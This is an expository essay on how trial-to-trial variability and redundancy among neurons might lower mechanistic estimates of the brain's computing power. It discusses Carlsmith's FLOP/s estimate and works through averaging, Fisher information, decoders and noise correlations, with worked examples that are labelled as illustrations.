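# Redundant noisy neurons and how far they should lower estimates of the brain's computation

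## Why noisy neurons might make the brain's operation count too high

Researchers who estimate the computing power of the human brain try to work out how many arithmetic operations per second a digital computer would need to match what the brain does. Most of them count the brain's nerve cells and the connections between those cells, estimate how often signals cross the connections, and assign one or more operations to each crossing. This method treats each cell as worth modelling, but individual cells respond erratically, and many cells often carry overlapping information. If a thousand unreliable cells together represent one number, such as the direction in which an object is moving, a computer could store that number in a single variable. Counting operations for all thousand cells would then give too high an estimate, though how much too high is an open question.

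### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that send and receive signals. A typical neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own down a long fibre, the axon. At rest, the voltage across its membrane is around −70 millivolts. If incoming signals raise the voltage to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, the spike, travels down the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives there can release a chemical that pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down. Modellers usually summarise the size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Most estimates of the brain's computation use the synaptic event, the arrival of one spike at one synapse, as their basic unit.

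Spikes are close to all-or-nothing, so a neuron passes information to other neurons mostly through the number and timing of its spikes. The number of spikes per second is its firing rate. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, but rates recorded in living animals are usually between 0.01 and 10.

### Why single neurons are unreliable

If an experimenter shows an animal the same picture fifty times, a neuron in its visual cortex will not respond the same way each time. Neuroscientists call this trial-to-trial variability. One common measure of it, the Fano factor, divides the variance of the spike count by its mean. It is 0 for a neuron that always fires the same number of spikes, and 1 for a neuron whose spikes come at random, each independent of the last. Some cortical neurons come close to 0, and others reach 1 or more.

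A single neuron with a score of 1 is an unreliable guide to its own firing rate. Suppose it fires 5 spikes per second on average, and downstream cells count its spikes over a fifth of a second, called the integration window. The expected count is one spike, with a standard deviation of one spike. At 10 spikes per second, the expected count would be two, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The downstream cells could not reliably tell the two rates apart from one such count.

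Some of the randomness comes from outside the brain, because photons reach the eye at random moments and odour molecules drift to their receptors by diffusion. More arises inside the neuron, where channels in the membrane open and close at random. This shifts the timing of spikes, and in very thin axons a single channel opening by chance can set off a spike that no input caused. Synapses also add a good deal of randomness. The chance that an arriving spike releases any chemical from a given release site is below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. When release does occur, the size of its effect on the receiving neuron typically varies from one release to the next by more than a fifth of its average.

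However, not all variability is noise. A circuit may begin each trial in a different state, so its response will differ for reasons other than chance. A neuron may also be signalling something the experimenter has not measured, and an efficiently coded signal looks random to anyone who does not know the code. This matters for the operation count because a computer model could leave out true noise without harm, but would lose part of what the brain was doing if it also left out an unrecognised signal.

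Groups of neurons respond more reliably than their individual members. *Stimulus encoding by specific inactivation of cortical neurons* compared the two in the visual cortex of 12 mice that watched patterns at various orientations. Individual neurons with a preferred orientation responded to it on 62% of presentations. Ensembles, which are groups of neurons that tend to become active together, responded to theirs on 91%. Both signals in this comparison were either on or off, so the figures show that the group is more reliable, but not how many of its neurons the animal could have done without.

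A population code represents a quantity through the joint activity of many neurons. Each neuron has a tuning curve, which is its average response as a function of the quantity. One cell might respond most to vertical edges, another to edges tilted by ten degrees, and others to the remaining orientations. One cell's response doesn't reliably indicate the orientation, but a cell that receives input from many of them can recover it, because the errors of independent neurons partly cancel when added.

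All this assumes that spike counts are what matter, which some neuroscientists deny. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* describes an influential model by Shadlen and Newsome in which a neuron's voltage wanders at random towards the firing threshold, so any fine timing in its inputs is lost. Only the firing rate can then carry information, and reading the rate reliably at any moment requires many neurons. According to the review, however, the voltage of real neurons in living animals does not wander in this way. It stays quiet for stretches and then makes large, brief jumps, as it would if groups of input neurons fired together. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, calls the rate-based view a methodological postulate with virtually no empirical or theoretical support. He argues that researchers have asked whether rates vary with stimuli, when they should have asked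 whether rates or individual spikes cause what happens next in the brain.

If Brette is right about most of the brain, two neurons with the same firing rate are not interchangeable, and a model that averages over them discards information that matters. But the case for a smaller operation count depends on large groups of neurons affecting the rest of the brain through a few shared quantities, however their spikes convey them, so the rate view need not hold everywhere.

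### How the mechanistic estimate counts

The best-known recent attempt to count the brain's operations is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted the figure for its forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive. His unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation), and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. He considered four methods and gave most weight to the mechanistic method. From here on, a "mechanistic estimate" means one that assigns a number of operations to each neuron, synapse or spike.

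The core of it is a multiplication. In the notation below, 1e13 stands for a 1 followed by 13 zeros.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 1e13 | 1e17 |

The spike rate is lower than many earlier authors assumed. Carlsmith's argument for this relies on the brain's energy supply, since spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 on assumptions that all understate the energy a spike uses.

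The low figure of 1 FLOP per synaptic event assumes the simplest picture of a synapse, in which a spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 allows for complications. One published model uses 40 FLOPs to compute how a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and learning may require more. Carlsmith also allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires. For roughly 1e11 neurons, that again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He rounds heavily and warns that the low and high figures are neither principled nor fully independent.

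Carlsmith's estimate considers noise only when he asks whether a model would need extra operations to imitate the randomness of synapses. He guesses that it would not, since drawing random numbers from a simple distribution takes little computation and many network models omit the randomness altogether. (Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, thought it an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complex ways.) So the estimate counts the same number of operations per arriving spike for a synapse that fails nine times in ten as for one that hardly ever fails. It also counts as many operations for a neuron that repeats, with errors, what its neighbours are already signalling as for one that signals something new.

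### The proposal to count variables instead

Carlsmith briefly discusses what he calls neuron populations and manifolds as one reason his range might be too high. He writes that his focus on individual neurons and synapses could be too fine-grained. Various popular models in neuroscience average over groups of neurons or treat them as redundant representations of a higher-level variable. One analysis of recordings also suggests that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons stays within about ten dimensions, meaning that about ten independent patterns are enough to describe it. Some of the redundancy may exist because neurons are unreliable, a problem that digital computers do not share. He concludes that the true budget could be smaller than his estimates, possibly much smaller, and that with more time this would be "on the top of my list for further investigation".

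The passage contains no calculation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of the same work, also lists noise, redundancy and low-dimensional activity among the reasons why fewer than 1e13 FLOP/s might do, without calculating their effect. He does give an example of how much counting parts can overestimate computation. The V100, a graphics chip made by Nvidia, has about 2e10 transistors and ticks about 1e9 times per second. An investigator who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

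The example is instructive but gives no number for the brain. As Carlsmith points out, the investigator could not tell from the transistor count that they should divide by 200,000, and computer parts do not correspond neatly to brain parts. Transistors are also grouped because it takes many of them to build one arithmetic unit, not because each is too noisy to work alone, and neurons may likewise be grouped to build larger units. The population argument rests on the more specific claim that much of the brain's hardware exists to repeat and average.

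Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, made that claim when Carlsmith interviewed him. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, which paraphrases the interview, reports his view that synapses are noisy, whereas silicon is not. He thought that the brain devotes "huge numbers of neurons" to one variable, probably because no neuron could represent it reliably alone. He gave this as an example of where the brain's solutions are known to be inefficient. He expected machines with human-level abilities to need less computation because they would use methods better suited to silicon.

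Meister was more cautious about the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye and probably the best understood part of the brain. He said that, in the extreme case, a working model of it would need a simple model neuron for every cell. A simpler model would probably do, because the retina has many regularities, and modeling a population of cells together can take less computation than modeling each cell separately. Such regularity need not involve noise. For example, a thousand cells that perform the same operation on different parts of an image are regular, but each carries different information. In the same conversation, Meister said that multiplying synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive seemed roughly the right way to estimate the brain's computation. The remarks in Open Philanthropy's notes support treating the mechanistic estimate as a reasonable upper limit, but they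 don't establish how far below it the true number lies, and they give no figure for "huge numbers".

Carlsmith's probabilities do not supply the missing figure either. In an appendix, he gives about 15% to a requirement below 1e13 FLOP/s, 30% to 1e13–1e15, 30% to 1e15–1e17, 20% to 1e17–1e21 and 5% to anything higher, with a median around 1e15. These figures cover only models with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain. He notes that this definition rules out simplifications that summarise groups of neurons. The 15% therefore reflects other possibilities, such as an average firing rate below 0.1 per second or a way to cover several spikes with one operation. He also finds it very plausible that modelling every neuron and synapse is in some sense overkill, but anyone who wants to allow for redundancy has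 to make that adjustment separately.

### The population discount

The size of that adjustment needs a name. The population discount is the factor by which an operation count is divided when a group of neurons is replaced by the variables it represents:

population discount = (FLOP/s to model the group neuron by neuron) ÷ (FLOP/s to compute the group's variables directly)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group contains 1,000 neurons and each receives 1,000 synaptic events per second. At one FLOP per event, the mechanistic estimate for the group is 1e6 FLOP/s. If a program could track the same variables as the group, with the same effects on the rest of the brain, using 1e4 FLOP/s, the discount would be 100. If that discount applied to every group in the brain, both ends of Carlsmith's range would be 100 times lower. A discount of 1 would mean that the program needs as many FLOP/s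 as the mechanistic estimate.

How far redundancy should lower the estimate depends on how many noisy neurons the brain uses to represent the same quantity. If ten are enough for the precision the brain needs, the estimate would fall only a little, but if it takes ten thousand, the estimate would fall a great deal. Researchers cannot determine this number from anatomy, because neurons that carry the same quantity need not sit together or look alike.

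The size of the discount also depends on how many variables the neurons jointly encode. If a thousand neurons encode one variable, the estimate can be lowered much more than if they encode fifty, because a program simulating fifty variables has to update each one and compute any effects they have on one another.

How far redundancy lowers the operation count also depends on what else the neurons do. *Multi-level encoding of reward, effort and choice across the frontal cortex* examined assemblies, groups of neurons with coordinated firing, during decisions that weighed a reward against the effort of getting it. Neurons whose own firing rates tracked a variable were more likely to belong to assemblies that tracked the same one. Still, roughly 40% to 60% of the neurons in an assembly did not individually track its variable. Some of them may have helped encode it in ways their individual firing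 rates don't show. Others may have been doing something else, which a program that kept only the assembly's variable would leave out. Any reduction in the count for such a group has to account for everything its neurons contribute.

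## What averaging independent neurons gains, in precision and in operations

A population discount depends on how much precision a group of neurons gains by averaging and how many operations a computer saves by keeping the average in one variable. Both can be calculated with short formulas if the neurons are independent, meaning that one neuron's error on a trial does not help predict another's. Real neurons often share some of their noise, so averaging usually improves precision less than these formulas imply.

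### The averaging law

The unreliable neuron described earlier fires one spike per window on average, with a standard deviation of one spike. Suppose 100 such neurons independently signal the same quantity, and a downstream cell adds their spikes. The expected total is 100. The variances of independent counts add, so the total has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The error is now 10% of the signal, compared with 100% for a single neuron. With 10,000 neurons it would be 1%. In general, N independent neurons multiply the signal by N but the noise by only √N, so the relative error falls as 1/√N.

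Counts of such random, independent spikes follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If each neuron fires r spikes per second and the window lasts T seconds, the expected total is NrT spikes, and the relative error e is

e = 1/√(NrT)

The precision here depends only on the total number of spikes, so counting spikes for longer can substitute for using more neurons. A single neuron that fires once per second would need 100 seconds to signal its rate to within 10%, which is too slow for an animal that has to react quickly. A thousand such neurons together need a tenth of a second.

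It is less clear how many neurons the brain pools in practice. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* mentions a proposal by Shadlen and Newsome that later stages of processing pool about 100 neurons with similar responses, which would cut the error to a tenth of a single neuron's. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, call averaging the simplest view of population coding. For neurons that each either fire or stay silent, they measure how well the total separates two stimuli by squaring the difference between the two average totals and dividing by the variance. In their example, the result is 100 for 100 independent neurons and 1,000 for 1,000. Because this measure is a squared ratio, ten times as many neurons raise the signal-to-noise ratio only about threefold.

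### Fisher information and bits

In most populations, neurons have different tuning curves, so a given neuron may provide a lot of information about one range of values and little about another. Fisher information measures how informative a neuron's response is at each value of the encoded quantity. It is the average squared slope of the response's log probability as a function of that quantity.

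For one Poisson neuron the calculation is short. Let f be the expected spike count at the current value of the quantity, and f′ the slope of the tuning curve there. The logarithm of the probability of k spikes is k log f − f − log k!, and its slope is (k/f − 1)f′. The variance of k is f, so the average square of this slope is

Fisher information = f′²/f

*A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) obtains the same result from the second derivative. A neuron's count is more useful for detecting a small change in the quantity where the tuning curve is steep, because the change then alters the count more. At a given slope, a higher mean count makes it less useful, because Poisson noise grows with the mean. A neuron fires most at the peak of its tuning curve, but the slope there is zero, so its count does not help detect a small change.

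The Fisher information of a population of independent neurons is the sum of each neuron's Fisher information, so a population with N times as many neurons of the same kinds has N times the Fisher information. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) applies this sum to a population whose tuning curves cover the stimulus range evenly, which makes the total the same at every stimulus value.

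The variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be smaller than the inverse of the Fisher information, a limit known as the Cramér–Rao bound. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes per window on average, and this average changes by one spike per degree of orientation. Its Fisher information is 0.1 per square degree, so an estimate from this neuron alone has a standard deviation of at least 3.2 degrees. For 100 such neurons, the limit is 0.32 degrees, as the 1/√N law predicts.

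Kang and Sompolinsky (2018) convert this into bits in *Mutual Information of Population Codes and Distance Measures in Probability Space*. They find that when a large population of independent neurons signals a continuous quantity, the information grows as half the base-2 logarithm of the Fisher information. Multiplying the number of neurons by N therefore adds ½ log₂ N bits, which is 3.3 bits for a factor of 100 and 6.6 bits for a factor of 10,000.

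Each additional bit of precision gained by averaging takes four times as many neurons, whereas a computer needs only one more binary digit. Carlsmith cites Koch's estimate that variables such as a neuron's membrane voltage have a resolution of 6 to 7 bits, and guesses that 8-bit operations would be precise enough for a model of the brain. Standard floating-point numbers have 32 bits. Gaining even 16 bits by averaging would take about 4.3 billion times as many neurons.

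Kang and Sompolinsky show that when the brain only has to choose among a fixed set of possibilities, the remaining uncertainty instead falls exponentially with the number of neurons. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in large recordings analysed as if the neurons were independent. One recording covered 8,991 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse viewing striped patterns at 32 orientations. A random sample of 63 neurons halved the uncertainty about the orientation, and 613 brought the information to within 1% of the maximum. For 32 natural images, the figures were 71 and 513. In the hippocampus, where some neurons signal the animal's location, it took 174 neurons to halve the uncertainty about which of 32 segments of a track the mouse was in, and even all 1,485 recorded neurons were too few to bring the information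 to within 1% of the maximum.

The other 8,378 visual neurons, more than nine tenths of the total, may not have been spare. Picking one of 32 orientations takes only 5 bits, and finer distinctions would take more neurons. The other neurons may also have been signalling something else. Independence is also a more realistic assumption in some cases than in others. It predicted the measured correlations between neurons well for the striped patterns, but less well for natural images and only partly in the hippocampus.

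### How a circuit can read the value out

Fisher information gives a limit on precision, but not a way for a downstream circuit to reach it. One simple method for estimating a direction is the population vector. Each neuron contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, with length equal to its spike count, and the sum of the arrows points in the estimated direction.

Keemink and van Rossum (2025), in *Biases in neural population codes with a few active neurons*, test this and other methods on a model of the four neurons a cricket uses to sense wind direction. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron for 0 degrees fires 8 spikes, the one for 90 degrees fires 6, and the other two stay silent. The arrows add up to a direction of about 37 degrees, which none of the four neurons prefers. Chance variation in each neuron's count tilts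 the sum, and in a larger population these tilts partly cancel.

Keemink and van Rossum find that having few neurons also biases the estimates, so that even their average over repeated trials misses the true direction. If the tuning curves are very narrow, only one neuron responds to directions close to its preferred one. It responds equally to winds slightly to the left and slightly to the right of that direction, so the average estimate is the preferred direction itself, even without noise. The bias shrinks as the number of neurons grows. Some neurons that look like spare copies may therefore be filling gaps between preferred values. A computer could leave these out too, since a number stored in memory has no such gaps.

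*Single trial Bayesian inference by population vector readout* uses a model of how barn owls locate sounds. With 25,000 neurons, the population vector came close to the Bayesian estimate on single trials. That estimate combines the evidence with prior expectations in the statistically best way. With 500 neurons, the population vector was less close, partly because few of those neurons responded to sounds from the side.

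The population vector can also waste information. Maximum likelihood picks the value that makes the observed spikes most probable. Keemink and van Rossum note that the population vector matches this method if the noise is Poisson and many bell-shaped tuning curves of a certain form overlap densely. Otherwise its estimates generally vary more than they need to. In *Population coding in mouse visual cortex*, the population vector identified the direction of a moving stimulus more often than chance, but much less often than more complex methods, and improved only slowly as the researchers added neurons. Most of the neurons responded to two opposite directions, so their arrows tended to cancel. A researcher relying on this method would conclude that the mouse needs far more neurons for the task than it does.

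An optimal linear decoder also adds up weighted spike counts, but its weights minimise the error. *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance* uses one version to correct for unevenly spread preferred directions. When the directions are evenly spread, this decoder performs the same as the population vector. *A general decoding strategy explains the relationship between behavior and correlated variability* gives the best weights for telling two nearby orientations apart. If the neurons are independent, each neuron's weight is proportional to the slope of its tuning curve divided by the variance of its count, so neurons with steep tuning curves and reliable counts have the most influence. The inverse of this decoder's error variance is the linear Fisher information. For independent Poisson neurons, it equals the sum of f′²/f over the population, where f is a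 neuron's mean count and f′ is the slope of its tuning curve. A weighted sum is then enough to reach the limit on precision for small differences, and even the simplest model of a neuron can compute one.

### From precision to operations

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement or a published estimate. A population of N source neurons represents one value and drives a population of M target neurons, which represent that value multiplied by a constant. Each source neuron connects to any given target neuron with probability p.

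*Autonomous driving controllers with neuromorphic spiking neural networks* describes how engineers build such a link in artificial networks. They give each source neuron a weight for reading out the value, and each target neuron a weight for how strongly the value should drive it. Each synapse's strength is the product of its source neuron's weight and its target neuron's weight, so thousands of synapses can together carry out a single multiplication.

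During one window, the source neurons fire NrT spikes. Each spike arrives at Mp synapses on average, which makes NMprT synaptic events. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, each of these costs one FLOP. The computer needs only one multiply-add, in which it multiplies the stored value by the constant and adds the result to the target variable. Since NrT equals 1/e², the discount is

population discount = NMprT = Mp/e²

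(This treats a multiply-add as one operation. Carlsmith counts it as two FLOPs, which would halve the discounts below.)

| | Smaller populations | Larger populations |
|---|---|---|
| Source neurons, N | 100 | 1,000 |
| Target neurons, M | 100 | 1,000 |
| Connection probability, p | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Firing rate, r | 1 per second | 1 per second |
| Window, T | 0.1 s | 0.01 s |
| Source spikes per window | 10 | 10 |
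| Relative error, e | 32% | 32% |
| Target neurons reached per spike | 10 | 100 |
| Synaptic events per window | 100 | 1,000 |
| Population discount | 100 | 1,000 |

The larger source population is no more precise, because it has only a tenth of the time to fire its 10 spikes. The discount is ten times higher because each spike reaches ten times as many target neurons, all of which help represent the same variable.

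If each target neuron instead used the value for a different purpose, the computer would need M multiply-adds per window, and the discount would fall to p/e², which is 1 in both cases. The entire saving would disappear. The saving therefore requires that the neurons receiving the signal be redundant, as well as that many neurons signal the same value.

The discount also depends heavily on the required precision. Halving the error takes four times as many spikes, but the computer still performs one operation, so the discount quadruples. An error of 32% is coarse, and the discount is larger for a population that must be more precise.

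Low firing rates have the opposite effect if the populations stay the same size. At Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, the two discounts would be 16 and 160, and the error would be 79%. The source populations would have to be about six times larger to bring the error back to 32%, which would also restore the original discounts.

### Faster updates and costs per neuron

The calculation so far assumes that the computer updates the value once per window. If it has to update the value k times per window, the discount is Mp/(ke²). With an update every millisecond, the smaller populations need 100 updates per window, which reduces their discount from 100 to 1. The larger populations need 10, which reduces theirs from 1,000 to 100.

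Such frequent updates will often be unnecessary, because an average over a tenth of a second changes little from one millisecond to the next. But a population's variable can sometimes change faster than the averaging window suggests. Boerlin, Machens and Denève (2013), in *Predictive Coding of Dynamical Variables in Balanced Spiking Networks*, simulated networks that followed a changing variable faster than the time over which the readout integrated their spikes. Some neurons' spikes raised the estimate and others' lowered it, so it could move quickly in either direction. A program that replaced such a network would have to update its variable as often as the network's variable changed.

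The comparison also depends on how the neuron-by-neuron model handles time. Carlsmith notes that some simulations update every synapse at every time step, not only when a spike arrives. At one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, that would take 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Compared with such a model, the smaller populations would still have a discount of 1,000 with millisecond updates, because 1,000 synapses connect them. But this discount would apply to a starting figure at least a hundred times higher than Carlsmith's range for synaptic events at one FLOP each.

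Carlsmith's low estimate for determining whether a neuron fires is 100 FLOP/s, or one simple operation every 10 milliseconds. Replacing M target neurons with a single variable that needs the same operation divides the compute for this step by M. The compute for synapses can fall by a larger factor, because N input neurons have N times M possible connections to the targets.

Suppose the smaller populations grow from 100 to 1,000 neurons each, while the window stays at a tenth of a second. Before the replacement, synaptic events and firing decisions in the target population each require 100,000 FLOP/s. Afterwards, the computer performs 10 multiply-adds per second for the connection and 100 FLOP/s for the variable's updates. The discount therefore rises from 100 to 10,000 on synaptic events and from 100 to 1,000 on firing decisions. The combined discount is about 1,800, well below the 10,000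 for synaptic events alone.

Synaptic events fall faster than firing decisions because the connection probability is held constant, so each target neuron receives 100 inputs instead of 10. If each neuron still received 10 inputs, both would fall by a factor of 1,000. More detailed neuron models would require more operations per firing decision, and a variable that produces no spikes might not need that detail. Leaving it out would save more operations, but because the neuron model is simpler, not because of averaging.

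### What the formula assumes

The discount formula assumes Poisson spike counts, independent neurons, one variable per population and a linear operation. If each population represented 10 variables and each target variable depended on all 10 source variables, the computer would need 100 multiply-adds per window. The discount would be 1 for the smaller populations and 10 for the larger ones. A nonlinear operation would also take more than one multiply-add, and the number would depend on the operation.

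Recordings from single neurons cannot confirm the other two assumptions. The intervals between a cortical neuron's spikes roughly follow the distribution a Poisson process would produce. As Brette points out, this is weak evidence that the spikes are random, since a neuron that encoded as much information as possible in spike timing would produce the same distribution.

Boerlin and colleagues built a network in which the variability of single neurons is a misleading guide to the population's precision. Each neuron fires only when its spike would improve the population's estimate, and fast connections then inhibit other neurons with the same role so that they do not repeat the correction. The neurons look like independent Poisson neurons, with Fano factors close to 1 and noise correlations no higher than 0.001. Yet the population's error falls with the number of neurons, N, as 1/N rather than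 1/√N. When the researchers combined spike trains from different trials, which destroys the coordination, the error rose to the level expected of independent Poisson neurons.

Coordination of this kind would lower the discount for a given precision. To reach an error of 10%, independent Poisson neurons need 100 spikes per window. If the error were instead one divided by the number of spikes, 10 spikes would be enough. The discount would then be Mp/e, a tenth of what the formula gives. But the fast connections that coordinate the neurons produce synaptic events of their own, which a mechanistic estimate would count even though a computer that stored the variable directly would not need them.

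## Why shared noise limits averaging

The formulas so far assume that neurons' errors are independent. But in recordings, on trials when one neuron fires more than usual for a given stimulus, others often do too. The noise correlation measures this tendency for a pair of neurons. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact step. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the neurons share, and how much this reduces precision depends on both the strength and the pattern of the shared noise.

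### The same correlation for every pair

Suppose N neurons respond to a quantity in the same way, each has a noise variance of σ², and every pair has the same correlation c. The variance of their total response is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of cσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

variance of the mean = σ²[1/N + c(1 − 1/N)]

If c is 0, the variance of the average is σ²/N. If c is positive, the variance approaches cσ² as N grows and never falls below it. Each neuron's noise can be treated as the sum of a private part, with variance (1 − c)σ², and a part shared by the whole group, with variance cσ². Averaging reduces the private part but not the shared part.

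The effective number of neurons is the number of independent neurons that would give the same precision:

effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)c)

However large N becomes, this cannot exceed 1/c.

| Neurons, N | Effective number, c = 0.01 | Effective number, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 10 |

Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke call 0.1 a typical noise correlation between neurons in the cortex and retina. At that correlation, a neuron added to a group of 100 contributes less than a hundredth of what a neuron with independent noise would.

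This calculation became prominent because it explained why a trained observer detects subtle changes in a stimulus only about as well as a single neuron can. If the neurons' noise were independent, an observer whose brain averaged many of them should do far better than any one neuron. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, recorded pairs of neurons simultaneously and found an average correlation of only 0.12. If every pair in a group had that correlation, the effective number of independent neurons could not exceed about 8, and averaging could not improve the ratio of signal to noise more than 2.9 times.

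Shadlen and Newsome (1998), in *The Variable Discharge of Cortical Neurons*, applied the same reasoning to how many neurons a cortical circuit should pool. They considered a period just long enough for each neuron to fire one spike on average. With a correlation of 0.2, the total from 100 neurons has a relative error of 45%, compared with 100% for one neuron. A single neuron would reach about the same precision in five such periods, so adding the other 99 mainly saves time. For correlations between 0.1 and 0.3, the gains level off at 50 to 100 neurons, and Shadlen and Newsome suggest that a group of this size may be the smallest signalling unit in the cortex.

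### Signal and noise directions

The ceiling of 1/c applies when all the neurons respond to the quantity in the same way. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, use a graph of two neurons to show what happens when they don't. Each axis shows one neuron's spike count. Each presentation of a stimulus is a point, and many presentations form a cloud. A slightly different stimulus gives a second cloud, and the line between the two centres is the signal direction. The more the clouds overlap, the more often a readout will confuse the stimuli.

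Positive noise correlation stretches both clouds along the rising diagonal, because the two counts tend to be high together or low together. If both neurons fire more for the second stimulus, the centres lie along the same diagonal, so the clouds overlap more. If one neuron fires more and the other less, the centres lie along the falling diagonal. The clouds are then narrower along the line between the centres, so they overlap less. In some cases between these extremes, the correlation makes no difference.

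Suppose two neurons' spike counts each have a variance of 1, each mean changes by one spike between two stimuli, and the correlation between the counts is 0.5. If the neurons were independent, their linear Fisher information would be 2. With the correlation, it is 1.33 if the means change in the same direction and 4 if they change in opposite directions. In the second case, the best readout subtracts one count from the other, which cancels much of the shared noise.

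A neuron's tuning curve alone therefore does not show how much the neuron adds to a group. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki, 2026) derives a formula for the information gained with each added neuron. The first neuron from the example has an information of 1 by itself. Adding a neuron that does not respond to the change at all raises the information to 1.33, because the new neuron's activity reveals part of the first one's noise and the readout can subtract it. If the added neuron does respond, and its mean rises by half a spike, the total is exactly 1, so the added neuron contributes nothing even though it is tuned to the quantity.

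Subtraction can greatly increase the effective number of neurons in a large population. Suppose half of 1,000 neurons fire more as the quantity increases, the other half fire less by the same amount, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Subtracting one half's total from the other's removes the shared noise completely. The effective number is then about 1,100, whereas it would be 9.9 if all the neurons responded in the same direction. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke explain that noise cancels in a similar way when bell-shaped tuning curves cover the stimulus range evenly. The total spike count then hardly depends on the stimulus, so the best readout gives some neurons positive weights and others negative weights, which cancels noise that affects all of them equally.

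Real correlations are seldom so uniform. Neurons with similar tuning tend to share more noise, and noise shared in this way is harder to cancel. In a model by Averbeck and colleagues, correlations that reach 0.1 between the most similar neurons change the information in a pair by less than 1%, but reduce the information in a few thousand neurons by a factor of almost 25. Experiments on pairs can therefore miss an effect that is very large in a population.

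Yet even with this pattern, precision need not level off. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke describe models in which tuning curves differ irregularly from neuron to neuron, while the shared noise varies smoothly across the population. The best weights for combining the neurons' responses are then irregular too, so the shared noise largely cancels and precision keeps growing with the number of neurons. Theorists have challenged the early argument from Zohary and colleagues' recordings on similar grounds, arguing that the correlations in those recordings do not necessarily mean that information levels off.

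A circuit benefits from such cancellation only if it has suitable weights. Averbeck and colleagues give the example of a machine that reports a number 10,000 times, with some error each time. The first two reports are independent, but the rest are copies of the second. The best estimate gives half the weight to the first report and half to all the others combined. Equal weights would give the first report almost no influence and double the error variance of the best estimate. The same problem arises for a neuron with thousands of inputs, and learning the correlations among those inputs takes a lot of data.

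### Correlations that raise information

Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2013), in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, show that some correlations between neurons could, in theory, greatly reduce the effect of noise. Their model has two pools of neurons, each responding more strongly to one of two stimuli. Comparing the pools' spike counts cancels noise that the pools share, but not noise confined to one pool. If N neurons have a correlation of c₁ within each pool and c₂ across pools, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 2(1 − c₁) + N(c₁ − c₂) in the symmetric version of the model. For 100 neurons with correlations of 0.01 within pools and 0.029 across them, this expression equals 0.08, compared with 2 for independent neurons.

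The chance of confusing the stimuli falls very steeply as this variance shrinks. In a simulated population of 90 neurons, correlations of about 0.01 to 0.03 made errors rarer by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Random differences between the neurons reduced errors further, by about fivefold on average in one example. But this mechanism works only if neurons with different preferences share slightly more noise than neurons with the same preference. Recordings usually show the opposite on average, so the model is better evidence that the effect is possible than that it is common.

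Strong noise correlations can also help neurons with similar tuning carry more information. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, recorded neighbouring cells in a rat retina. Shared noise generally reduced the information in pairs of cells when the retina was shown a flickering checkerboard, but increased it for moving discs. With the discs, the noise correlations were about as strong as the correlations that the stimulus produced. Positive noise correlation makes the sum of two cells' counts noisier and the difference less noisy, and if it is strong enough, the gain from the difference outweighs the loss from the sum. In their model of a larger population, strong noise correlations improved the coding of fine details at the expense of broad features, which the cells already signal well.

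*Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* reports, by contrast, that removing the shared noise from a model of the retina made responses easier to distinguish at every population size. The two results may be compatible, since the studies used different stimuli and measures. Mahuas and colleagues measured the total information about the stimulus, whereas the retinal study measured how well responses separate similar stimuli.

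### Noise that no readout can remove

Suppose an animal looks at an edge tilted at 45 degrees, but noise in its eyes makes the signal reaching the cortex correspond to 46 degrees. Cortical neurons whose tuning curves rise at that point will fire slightly more, and those whose curves fall will fire slightly less. They would respond the same way to a real edge at 46 degrees, so no way of weighting their responses can correct the error. Shared noise of this kind is called an information-limiting correlation, or differential correlation.

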